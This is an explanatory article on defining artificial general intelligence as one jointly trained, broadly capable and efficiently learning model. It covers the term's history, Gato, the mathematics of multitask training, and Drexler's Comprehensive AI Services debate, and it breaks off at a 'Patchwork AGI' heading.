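# Defining artificial general intelligence as a single, broadly capable model that learns efficiently

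## Where the term came from and what this definition says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that could handle roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can, instead of one or a handful. The term has no agreed definition. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a common one in its briefing *AGI*, which describes a system that would match or exceed human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test.

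One definition of AGI requires a single, jointly trained model that is broadly capable and learns new things efficiently. This single-model definition differs from most others because it covers how developers build the system and how it learns, as well as what it can do. Threshold definitions, including those that AI companies later adopted, require only a stated level of performance, regardless of how developers reach it.

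Writers usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, which *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines as AI that developers deliberately train for a particular task or a small set of tasks, such as recognising images or playing chess, and must retrain before it can do anything else. Such systems can still be powerful. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists several that outperform every human at the job they were built for, including AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence.

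### From general problem solving to chess

Artificial intelligence research aimed at general intelligence from the start. John McCarthy introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, partly to distinguish the new work from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines (Nautilus, *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name*, 2026). The proposal was based on the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two other founders of the field, preferred the name "complex information processing" but were just as ambitious. In 1958 they predicted that within the foreseeable future the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind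 has been applied". In 1970 Marvin Minsky was still predicting that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

By then most researchers had turned to more modest goals. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, dates the change to the end of the 1960s, when the field took up specific problems. It later turned to those with economic value, such as detecting cancer in radiologic images. Chess is the standard example of a specific problem. Winning at it did not require general intelligence, although Douglas Hofstadter, among others, argued in 1979 that it would. Chess is what Simon called a well-structured problem. The position on the board is fully known, the rules fix every legal move, and there is a definite test for having won. A program can therefore search the tree of possible moves and replies for a good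 path, which is far simpler than thinking in general. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Results like this led some researchers to feel that the field had strayed from its original goal. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says that "AGI" caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among people who wanted to return to that goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, considered the term pejorative because it divided researchers into those with a serious aim and those supposedly wasting their time on games. She points out that many of the narrow projects later helped to advance machine intelligence. Both accounts can be true. The original goal needed a separate name only because "artificial intelligence" had come to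 include chess programs.

### Two coinages

The phrase appeared in print before that community adopted it. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper written for a November 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories, especially in combination with advanced AI, would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. He needed a term for AI that could run such factories and weapons without people. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that equal or outdo the brain in speed and complexity, can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and can serve in essentially any phase of industry or war that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such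 as running a mine or planning a battle.

That definition is based on breadth of use. Gubrud included the ability to acquire knowledge but gave no figure for how quickly, and he left open whether one program or many would do the work. He imagined large numbers of these machines networked together to work on big problems.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and the term arose again about five years later. According to Ben Goertzel's August 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI around 2002. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. A commentary on the Chinese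 news site Huxiu, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), adds that the researchers Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky also took part in the discussion. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, and he claims credit for spreading the term, not for inventing it.

The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was then using for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd name for a program like Deep Blue, and that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim associated with John Searle, that a system which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General intelligence" also had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the common element that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others.

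Goertzel acknowledged the name's weaknesses. "Intelligence" has no settled meaning, and Legg helped collect more than seventy definitions of it. "General" is awkward too, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and Goertzel had by then proposed a formal measure of it.

### Models, systems and benchmarks

An example of "one jointly trained model" is Gato, a DeepMind network described in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022). Gato can hold a conversation, caption images, play Atari video games and stack blocks with a robot arm.

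Here, a model is one trained network together with its weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input. Gato has about 1.2 billion weights. Unlike a standard computer program, which is a list of instructions that someone wrote, a network starts with useless weights, and training adjusts them in many small steps so that the network scores better on some measure.

For Gato the measure was prediction. Reed and colleagues cut all their data into tokens, the small units that the network takes in one after another (pieces of text, patches of an image, button presses, movements of a robot's joints), and laid them out in sequences. For a sequence of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the network with weights $\theta$ gives a probability that breaks up token by token:

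$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n;\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

Each factor on the right is the probability that the network assigns to the next token given all the earlier ones, written $x_{<i}$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise these probabilities wherever the next token is text or an action; Gato does not predict the images it sees. The same $\theta$ appears in every factor, so correcting a mistake in a video game also changes the weights that the network uses to write a caption. Adjusting one shared set of weights on many tasks or kinds of data together is called joint training.

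A language model is a model that developers train in this way on text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and reason. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that guessing the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, even though the task sounds narrow.

People usually use a model as part of a system, which is one or more models plus the tools, memory and software that run them. The harness is the part of that software that feeds the model its inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it keeps between steps. The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC Prize, a testing organisation, ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. According to the AGI Society, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9%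 with an adapter that preserved OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. Anyone who asks whether "Astra" is an AGI therefore has to decide whether the name refers to the model alone or to a system with a particular harness.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark. In its simplest form, a benchmark is a set of problems with correct answers that researchers can use to compare models. A high score shows that a model reached a certain level but, as Roitblat stresses, it cannot show how, because a method that works only on that test may score the same as one that works on everything. This is a real limitation for a definition that is partly about how a system is built.

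### The three conditions

The one-model condition requires the system to be built as a single network, with one set of jointly trained weights, that handles every task. Gato is the clearest example. Reed and colleagues stress that "the same network with the same weights" does everything, using context to select whether to produce a word, a button press or a joint movement. They trained it on 604 distinct tasks. On more than 450 simulated control tasks, it scored above 50 on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is an expert's score on that task. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* records the argument Gato set off over whether AGI was now simply a matter of scale.

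Broad capability refers to what the model can already do. *A Definition of AGI* is the fullest source for this condition, and it defines AGI as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". That phrase covers both range and level of skill, which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, treats as separate dimensions. His examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. The single-model definition emphasizes range. It also requires some skill, since a model that attempts everything and succeeds at nothing is not capable, but the condition as stated does not specify how much.

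Efficient learning concerns how a model handles something new, and the usual measure is sample efficiency, meaning how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given skill. The best-known source is François Chollet's 2019 essay *On the Measure of Intelligence*. In Huxiu's summary, Chollet holds that intelligence lies in learning efficiently to do something nobody has taught you, and that enlarging a model or feeding it more data does not amount to intelligence. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* lists whether AGI has to match human sample efficiency among the points that are actively disputed.

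These conditions do not seem to share a founding text. The definition is best regarded as a composite, with Reed and colleagues as the main source for one model, *A Definition of AGI* for breadth and Chollet for learning. Reed and colleagues come closest to combining all three. They set out to test the hypothesis that one agent can be trained to be generally capable on a large number of tasks, and can then adapt, with little extra data, to an even larger number. But this is a hypothesis about what training can achieve, not a definition of AGI, and they say plainly that no agent will excel at every imaginable task. IEEE also comes close. Its account of generality covers breadth and learning, since it includes acquiring new skills efficiently and carrying knowledge from one setting to another, but it refers only to "a machine" and doesn't specify the number of models.

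### Five test cases

Five cases, some real and some imaginary, help to keep the conditions apart.

In this example, the specialist is a chess engine, a network trained only on chess that plays better than any living person. Its inputs are chess positions and its outputs are chess moves, so nobody can even ask it a question about cooking.

The bundle is a thousand specialists like that one, each for a different task, behind a program that reads each request and passes it to the specialist that fits. Developers trained each specialist separately, with its own weights and data, and nothing one specialist learned reaches the others. A user would see only a single product with a thousand skills. To add another skill, the developers train another specialist and put it on the program's list. Until recently, ordinary practice was fairly close to this. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI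 and Law* (2023) describes how developers used to take a base model and adjust it once for each kind of task, so that they had one model for judging the sentiment of a sentence and another for summarising documents. Unlike the bundle's specialists, those models shared a starting point.

The frozen model is a broad language model whose weights no longer change. It can write code, explain a contract and translate a letter. It can also get better at a task by using material in its current input, such as worked examples in the user's message, which researchers call in-context learning. But when the next conversation starts, the examples are gone and the weights are unchanged. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* also describes a language model's store of knowledge as frozen once training on books, blogs and other material is over.

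The equipped model is that same model inside a harness, with tools and a place to store notes. It can search the web, run a program to check its arithmetic, and write down on Monday how a company's filing system works. On Friday the harness puts the note back into the model's input, and the work goes faster even though the model's weights haven't changed. IEEE counts this as one of the main lines of AGI research, in which developers wrap a large model in planning loops, tools and external memory so that it can break up long tasks and act on the results.

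The quick learner is an imaginary system, a single small network that knows very little. At first it cannot translate a sentence or play a legal game of chess, but it can do any task well after seeing a few examples. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, described a related idea to Musser, saying that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. Young children are the closest living comparison, though an imperfect one. The psychologist Alison Gopnik points out in Scientific American that the flexibility that helps small children learn quickly also makes them poor long-term planners, and she doubts that any single kind of intelligence could do everything.

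## What "one jointly trained model" means

The one-model condition requires a single set of weights trained jointly on all the tasks. Sharing an architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) is not enough, because training it separately on each of fifty games produces fifty models. Reed and colleagues point out that researchers often use the same architecture for every task in a set but train different weights for each one.

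### How joint training works

Training requires a loss, a number that is high when the network does a task badly and low when it does it well. For several tasks, developers add the losses together:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on task $i$, $\theta$ is the shared set of weights, and $w_i$ sets how much the task counts. Developers often set $w_i$ indirectly, by choosing each task's share of the training data. On average, about 85% of Gato's training data came from control tasks, such as playing games and moving robot arms, and about 15% from text and images.

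For each task, the training program then calculates a gradient, $g_i$. This is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the task's loss rises as that weight increases. A small step in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss. In joint training the program combines the gradients and takes a single step, whose size depends on a small number $\eta$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i g_i$$

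Every task uses the new weights from then on, so the effect of the step on one task depends partly on the others. With two tasks that count equally ($w_1 = w_2 = 1$), the loss on task 1 changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\,(g_1 \cdot g_1 + g_1 \cdot g_2)$$

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. The term $g_1 \cdot g_1$ is never negative and represents the progress that task 1 would have made alone. The term $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is the effect of training on task 2 at the same time. Task 1 improves faster than it would have alone if this term is positive, and more slowly if it is negative. If the term is negative enough to outweigh $g_1 \cdot g_1$, task 1 gets worse. Transfer is the sum of these effects of one task on another over a whole training run.

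Suppose a network has only two weights, task 1 is captioning images, and task 2 is playing a video game. Let the gradients of the two losses be $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 1)$. The gradients sum to $(-1, 1)$, so a gradient descent step changes the weights by $\eta(1, -1)$. The game's loss falls by $3\eta$, but the captioning loss rises by $\eta$. Training minimizes only the combined loss, which falls by $2\eta$, so it takes this step even though the network gets worse at captioning.

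Suppose instead that $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (1, 1)$. Both tasks then gain from joint training. The captioning loss falls by $2\eta$, twice as much as it would if the network trained on captions alone with the same $\eta$, and the game's loss falls by $3\eta$ instead of $2\eta$.

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so that $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative. Conflict alone does little harm. For example, $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$ conflict, but a small step along the negative of their sum lowers both losses. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does serious harm when it coincides with both a large difference in gradient size, so that one gradient dominates the sum, and sharp curvature in the loss, so that the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a normal-sized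 step.

Their remedy is to remove the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. When two gradients conflict, the training program replaces each with its projection at right angles to the other. In the harmful example above, the captioning gradient becomes $(0.2, 0.4)$ and the game's becomes $(0, 1)$. A step against the new sum lowers the captioning loss by $0.2\eta$ and the game's by $\eta$. On a difficult set of reinforcement learning problems, in which a program learns from rewards, the method improved results by more than 30% in absolute terms. Some harmful transfer therefore comes from how developers train a network and doesn't prove that the tasks are incompatible.

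### From small shared networks to Gato

The standard method in machine learning was once to learn one task at a time. People split large problems into parts, trained a network on each part and then combined the networks. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) argued that this often wasted information, because the training data for one task can teach a network something useful about another.

His networks were tiny by today's standards. In one experiment, Caruana trained a network with 16 hidden units (the nodes between input and output) to predict which way to steer from images of a simulated road. He also trained it to predict eight other things, such as the position of the road's left edge. Its steering error was 16% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone, and 28% lower than the average for those networks, although all of them were trained on the same images. He also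 used 14,199 hospital records to train a network with 64 hidden units to identify pneumonia patients at low risk of dying. Training it to predict the results of 35 lab tests as well cut its error rate by 6% to 12%, although the improvement was statistically significant at only three of the five cut-offs he tried.

These gains might have come from something other than the content of the extra tasks, such as added noise, which sometimes helps a network. To check, Caruana shuffled the answers to the extra tasks among the training examples. This kept the number of tasks and the set of answers the same but made the answers unrelated to the inputs. The gains disappeared, and he concluded that they had come from information in the related tasks. If both steering and edge-finding depend on detecting the edge of the road, then each task supplies separate, noisy evidence about how to detect it, and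 the network can average the two. Caruana used the term "eavesdropping" for cases where a feature is easy to learn from one task but hard to learn from another, and the harder task uses what the network learned from the easier one.

Joint training may also make performance on some tasks worse. When Caruana trained a network to predict what a robot would sense 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres ahead, joint training cut the error at 8 metres by 11% but raised it by 3% at 1 metre. The increase was not statistically significant, but he suspected that joint training might often improve performance on hard tasks while reducing it on easy ones.

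All of Caruana's extra tasks came from the same domain as the main one. In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) asked whether one network could learn tasks from quite different domains. They trained their MultiModel on eight datasets at once, covering speech recognition, image classification, image captioning, parsing (working out the grammatical structure of English sentences) and four directions of translation. Small networks for each kind of data converted inputs into a common format and the results back, while a large shared network did most of the processing.

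The joint model did about as well as the same design trained on one task at a time when a task had plenty of data, and better when it had little. Speech recognition accuracy rose from 23% to 41%, while image classification accuracy slipped from 67% to 66%. The oddest result was that training on photographs improved parsing. The model got 11.7% of sentences entirely right when trained on parsing alone, 12.7% when ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was added, and 14.5% when trained on all eight datasets. Kaiser and colleagues suggested that even tasks this different share some basic computations. Sharing may not explain all of the improvement, though, because some layers of the eight-task model could draw on 240 small sub-networks, compared with only 60 in the single-task models. The MultiModel was also well behind the best specialised models of the time. On ImageNet, its top five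 guesses included the correct label 86% of the time, compared with 95% for the leading system.

By 2019, the two most ambitious multitask projects in language had used 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) thought the approach might need hundreds or thousands, which would be too many to assemble by hand. They proposed to let ordinary text supply the tasks. Web pages contain many accidental demonstrations, such as a sentence that quotes a French phrase and then translates it into English. A network that predicts the next word will do better on such a page if it can translate. Its single prediction loss implicitly includes the separate losses $L_i$ in the formula above, so nobody has to list them.

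The result was GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web documents. Without training for the task, it matched or beat three of four comparison systems at answering questions about a passage, though those systems had learned from more than 127,000 examples. It was much weaker on other tasks. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, and its summaries of news articles barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described its abilities in translation and summarising as rudimentary.

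GPT-2 showed that one training objective could produce many skills, but not that the skills helped one another. Unlike Caruana and Kaiser, Radford and colleagues did not train comparison models on one task at a time. Their best evidence of transfer came about by accident. They had filtered out non-English pages, which left only about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 500 times less than translation researchers normally used. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, when translating from French into English, but only 5 from English into French. Radford and colleagues attributed the difference to the model's strong command of English. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5 from French into English.

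Gato extended joint training from text to action, and Reed and colleagues tested for transfer. They held back four tasks, trained models on different selections of the remaining data, and then trained each model further on a small number of demonstrations of the held-back task. The results varied widely. Training on all the data worked best for swinging up a pole on a cart and for a robot assembly task. Training only on images and text didn't affect performance on the pole task and worsened it on the assembly task, but it helped in a three-dimensional world where the agent collects apples, perhaps because that world looks fairly natural. In the Atari game Boxing, the model with no earlier training seemed to do best, and Reed and colleagues suspect this is because Boxing looks too different from everything else in the data.

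Breadth also weakened Gato's performance. Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Atari games alone, and it beat the average human at 44 of them, while Gato matched or beat the average human at 23. O'Reilly likewise judged Gato to be generally worse than models with a single function. Reed and colleagues thought that a larger network might close the gap, but they had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time.

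### Recent results on text and images

Work from 2026 on models that handle both text and images finds the same mixture of help and harm, and begins to explain it. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) describes experiments that combined 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion tokens of text with the same range of multimodal data, which pairs text with images. For a fixed amount of visual data, adding text consistently made the model better at generating images, partly because the image tests start from written prompts, and a model that handles language better will also follow the prompt better. Visual data had hardly any effect on the model's performance with language. Models trained on both kinds of data also answered questions about pictures better than models trained on text alone.

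*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the outcome of joint training depends on how complex the tasks are and which parts of the network they share. Simple tasks in one medium tend to help with the other. Complex tasks compete for the network's limited capacity, which can outweigh the benefit. As a compromise, the paper recommends that text and images share the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, but have separate feed-forward layers, which process each token individually. If that is right, the same two tasks can help each other or interfere, depending on the network's design.

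The most striking case of successful transfer comes from robot control. After Reed and colleagues trained Gato further on 500 demonstrations of a robot arm stacking a blue block on a green one, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. The difference is less surprising given that Gato's earlier training data included many examples of the same kind of arm stacking red blocks on blue ones. The experiment shows that a model can reuse a skill for a closely related task, but not that learning to read or caption images helped Gato control the arm.

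### Should a definition require joint training?

People who favour including joint training in the definition argue that shared weights can let a model use what it learns in one domain in another, whereas a bundle of separate models has no route for this. They think of generality as more than a long list of skills. They want what the system knows about physics, for example, to be available when it writes a story or plans a journey.

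Reed and colleagues also mention an argument from neuroscience. In 1978 Vernon Mountcastle reported that columns of neurons in the cortex behave similarly whether they deal with vision, hearing or movement, and some researchers have inferred that one algorithm might be enough for intelligence. Even if they are right, the argument supports using a single learning method more than it supports using a single set of weights.

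In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) are sceptical of the drive towards unification in machine learning. They mainly criticise the spread of one architecture, the transformer, through almost every branch of the field, but much of their argument also applies to single models that cover many domains. They deny that resemblance to the brain is a good reason for unification, because engineers have repeatedly chosen what works over what is biologically plausible. For instance, the usual way of calculating gradients relies on information from the whole network, whereas learning in the brain appears to be more local. They also doubt that unification makes things simpler, because it leaves fewer models but makes each one more complicated and harder to understand.

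Fishman and Hancox-Li add some practical risks. People are tempted to do without subject experts when a model supposedly works everywhere. If every field uses the same method, scientists can no longer check a result by reaching it through independent methods. And once researchers have put years of work into one approach, it becomes harder to find out whether another would have been better. Fishman and Hancox-Li accept one benefit, that shared tools make it easier for people in different fields to read and use each other's work. The risks are good reasons not to rely entirely on unified models, but they have little bearing on whether such a model, if it worked, should count as an AGI.

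Another of their points is more damaging to the definition. Drawing on a Stanford report about general-purpose models, they describe a spectrum from networks that use a few mechanisms for many tasks to networks that are effectively many models "glued" together within one set of weights, with a separate mechanism for each task. They considered it unclear where current models fell. Caruana's work shows that separate mechanisms within one network are a real possibility. He trained one network on 120 artificial functions and measured which hidden units each function relied on. Functions with more in common shared more units, while unrelated functions tended to use different ones. Joint training makes sharing possible, but how much occurs depends on the tasks and the network.

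A more basic objection is that training history shouldn't matter if behaviour is the same. Suppose two systems give the same answer to every question, but one learned everything together and engineers assembled the other from separate parts. It would seem arbitrary to call only the first generally intelligent, just as it would be odd to deny that someone speaks French because of how she learned it.

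The strength of this objection depends on what "the same behaviour" covers. If the systems match only on the thousand tasks that someone has tested, they may still differ on the next one, and how their developers built them is useful evidence of how they will perform on it. For example, a task that combines legal reasoning with reading diagrams might suit a network that learned both together better than two programs that each learned one. But if the systems also match on every unfamiliar task and learn new ones equally quickly, joint training is no further evidence of what they can do, because breadth and efficient learning already cover everything it was supposed to provide. The objection therefore seems right that joint training is better regarded as a likely cause of general intelligence than as a part of it. A definition that requires joint training is partly a decision about what to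 count as one system.

A network's answers alone would not reveal whether it uses the same mechanisms for many tasks, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to understand or check the system, whatever they call it. As the Stanford report argues, if the mechanisms are shared, an explanation of how the network handles one task helps to explain the others. If they are separate, researchers have to study every task individually.

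Anyone who values joint training for the sake of transfer could measure transfer directly by leaving one domain out of the training data and checking whether performance in the others gets worse. Each comparison requires training a new model, which takes a lot of computing power. Even in 2022, Reed and colleagues used a version of Gato with only 364 million weights for their transfer experiments to save computing power.

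### Clear and borderline cases

The condition is easy to apply to most of the five test cases. The specialist is one model, but it fails because its developers trained it only on chess rather than jointly on many tasks. The bundle fails because each of its thousand parts has separate weights. The frozen model passes because the condition concerns how the weights got their values, not whether they can still change. The equipped model contains the same network, so that part passes, but its tools and notes lie outside the weights. The quick learner is a single network, but its description does not specify whether it trained on many tasks or hardly any.

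Real systems are often less clear-cut. A reasonable test is whether the finished system has one set of weights that its developers trained on all the relevant domains, with later training building on earlier training.

**Mixture-of-experts models** count as one jointly trained model. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a gating network that selects a few of them for each input. The MultiModel had two such layers, each with 240 experts, of which the gate selected four at a time during training. Training adjusts the experts and the gate together, under the same combined loss, whereas the models in a bundle are trained separately. Every input also passes through layers that all the tasks share. An expert need not correspond to a task that a person would recognise. Models with separate feed-forward layers for text and images count for the same reason,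 as long as the rest of the network is shared. Such a design gradually becomes a bundle as developers share less of the network, and there is no sharp point at which it stops being one model.

**Fine-tuned variants.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small amount of data for a particular purpose. Each resulting variant is one model and inherits whatever the original learned jointly. A family of variants is not one model, because what one variant learns after the split is not shared with the others. For example, the 60% success rate at stacking blue on green belongs to a version of Gato that had trained on those demonstrations, so it would be wrong to count it among the original network's results. O'Reilly expected specialised training on top of general models to be more useful in the short term than one ever-larger generalist. That may well be a good way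 to build products, but it produces many models rather than one.

A **merged model** is made by combining networks after training, for instance by averaging the weights of several variants of the same base model. The result has a single set of weights, so it counts as one model. Its base model's abilities were trained jointly, but no training step covered all the newer skills together. A merged model therefore meets the joint training requirement only in part, unless its developers then train it on the combined tasks.

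**Models distilled from specialists.** Distillation means training one network to imitate the outputs of others. Reed and colleagues trained 50 separate specialists on 50 simulated robot tasks, then trained one network with 79 million weights on recordings of what the specialists did. It succeeded 96.6% of the time on average. Such a network counts as one jointly trained model, because its own weights came from joint training and the specialists only supplied the data. Excluding it would also exclude Gato, whose game and simulated control data came largely from specialist programs. But Yu and colleagues point out that if specialists first have to learn every task separately, developers lose the efficiency they hoped to gain by training on the tasks together.

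**Training in stages.** Joint training can happen in several stages, as long as each stage continues to adjust the same weights and the earlier abilities survive. Requiring everything to happen at the same time would rule out nearly all of today's language models, because developers usually train them in stages. Earlier abilities might not survive if a later stage includes only new tasks. In the combined loss, $w_i$ is then zero for all the old tasks, and nothing in training prevents their losses from rising.

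*RoboCat* (2023) describes one way round this. Its developers fine-tuned a general robot-control model on new tasks, using 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each real-world task. The fine-tuned models then generated more data by practising, which the developers added to the general model's next round of training. Training and fine-tuning together covered 253 tasks. Fine-tuning produced several models, each with skills the others lacked, and only the next round of general training combined those skills in one set of weights.

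## Whether an assembly of systems could count instead

The one-model condition excludes a bundle of systems no matter how many tasks the bundle covers. Some researchers object that general capability could belong to a large collection of limited systems that work together, much as a company can build an airliner although no employee could build one alone.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gave the fullest account of this idea, which he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is a task that an AI system performs for a person or another system, such as translating a text, recognising speech or designing a machine part. Drexler defines services by what they do and leaves open how they work. He argues that practical tasks are nearly always limited in scope and duration, or that developers can easily limit them. A translation system,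 for example, receives one text, produces another and stops. It may need to know a lot of history, psychology and chemistry to translate well, but training it for quality and efficiency will direct all that knowledge at translation.

A fixed list of services would never cover everything, because people keep wanting new things. Drexler therefore treats developing services as a service too. He divides it into tasks such as interpreting a request, asking for clarification, suggesting designs, building and testing a system, and upgrading it after feedback from users. These are all human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks in general, it can automate these as well. Suppose a hospital wants to schedule its operating theatres and no suitable service exists. The development services would ask the staff what they need, then design, train and test a scheduler. The scheduler would not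 need the ability to build software. Some of the new services would also be better at developing AI, so AI as a whole could keep improving without any one system rewriting itself.

Something also has to match each request to a service. Drexler suggests describing both as vectors, or lists of numbers, in a shared "task space", and training these descriptions so that each service lies close to the tasks it does well. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

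$$\text{sim}(q,k) = \frac{q \cdot k}{\|q\|\,\|k\|}$$

Here $q$ describes the task, $k$ describes the service, and the double bars give the length of a vector. The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose there are only two services, a translator at $(1, 0, 0)$ and an image classifier at $(0, 1, 0)$. A request to label a photograph in French, at $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, has a similarity of 0.6 to the translator and 0.8 to the classifier, so the system might use both. A request to plan a delivery route, at $(0.1, 0.1, 0.99)$, has a similarity of only about 0.1 to each.

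Drexler pictures services as tiles that cover regions of this space, with larger tiles for broader services. The delivery route falls in a gap between tiles, so it would go to a development service, which could train a model for it, although the first user would have to wait and pay for the data and computing power. If that failed, a broader research service could search for new network designs and training methods. Searching for nearby vectors is practical even on a huge scale, and Drexler notes that the retailer Alibaba already used it to match billions of products and customers. Placing an unfamiliar task in the right part of the space is probably much harder, because it requires some understanding of the task.

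Drexler considers the "C" (comprehensive) in CAIS effectively equivalent to the "G" (general) in AGI if the services include developing new ones. He sees no need for a single general agent, because people value AI for the services it provides, and one of those services could coordinate the others behind a seamless interface. Putting everything inside one agent would not simplify the work, since the agent would still need the equivalent of every service and a way to coordinate them. These would be hidden from its developers, who could no longer test each part separately or have independent parts check one another.

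He also doubts that training one system for everything would work well. Fields such as organic chemistry and financial management depend on each other so little that people learn them separately and in parallel, and he expects this to be efficient for machines too. He asks what inputs, outputs and objectives could train one system well for both witty conversation and skilful driving, when researchers had trouble getting learning to transfer even between similar games.

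Much of Drexler's argument is aimed at an "AGI agent" that modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world. The frozen model does neither and still meets the single-model condition. His doubts about training are more relevant to the definition. Gato later combined conversation and robot control in one set of weights, although its weaker results on Atari games suggest that breadth can reduce performance.

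### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Drexler that AI services might well replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs long before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he did not expect services to remain competitive. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo thought that combining modules to do well at an unfamiliar task would require a broad understanding of the world. If so, the coordinator might need to be generally intelligent itself.

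Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had written a long summary of Drexler's report, replied that a service can have broad understanding, and gave translation as an example. He added that the coordinator could also consist of smaller services. Ngo had anticipated this answer and said the real disagreement would then be about how well such a coordinator could compete with a unified one.

They also disagreed about which precedent to trust. Ngo pointed out that the only known general intelligence, our own, evolved in individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Shah considered the history of technology better evidence, since people usually make progress through research and development on particular problems. Ngo answered that no past technology resembled a distributed system that could do every human task. Shah still trusted the history of technology more but agreed that evolution deserved some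 weight.

Shah defended Drexler with reservations. He thought that with enough data, computing power and model capacity, a unified system would outperform a collection of services on any particular task similar to those it had trained on, but he expected the collection to cope better with unfamiliar conditions. About two years later he said that structured systems would handle the most complex tasks possible at any given time, and that unified systems would take over those tasks as resources grew. In correspondence with Shah, Drexler maintained that subjects such as celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct connections because of the nature of the subjects themselves. Shah suspected that the lack of connections has more to do with the limits of human minds.

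Ngo argued that a system able to do any task might have to operate over arbitrarily long periods. Shah had suggested elsewhere that several services, each with a limited job, could together be generally intelligent. For example, one could spend an hour making a plan and another could carry out the next step. Ngo thought the question probably depended on how far long tasks can be broken into smaller ones, and Shah agreed that this was the crux.

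A task divides well when its parts need little information from one another. Translators can split a long manual by chapter once they have agreed on a glossary. A mathematical proof also divides into smaller results that people can check separately, but choosing those results may be most of the work, and the right choice may depend on difficulties that appear only later. A collection of services could therefore be very capable if most hard tasks are like translating the manual, but if most are like finding a proof, much of the intelligence has to be in whatever divides the work.

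### Patchwork AGI

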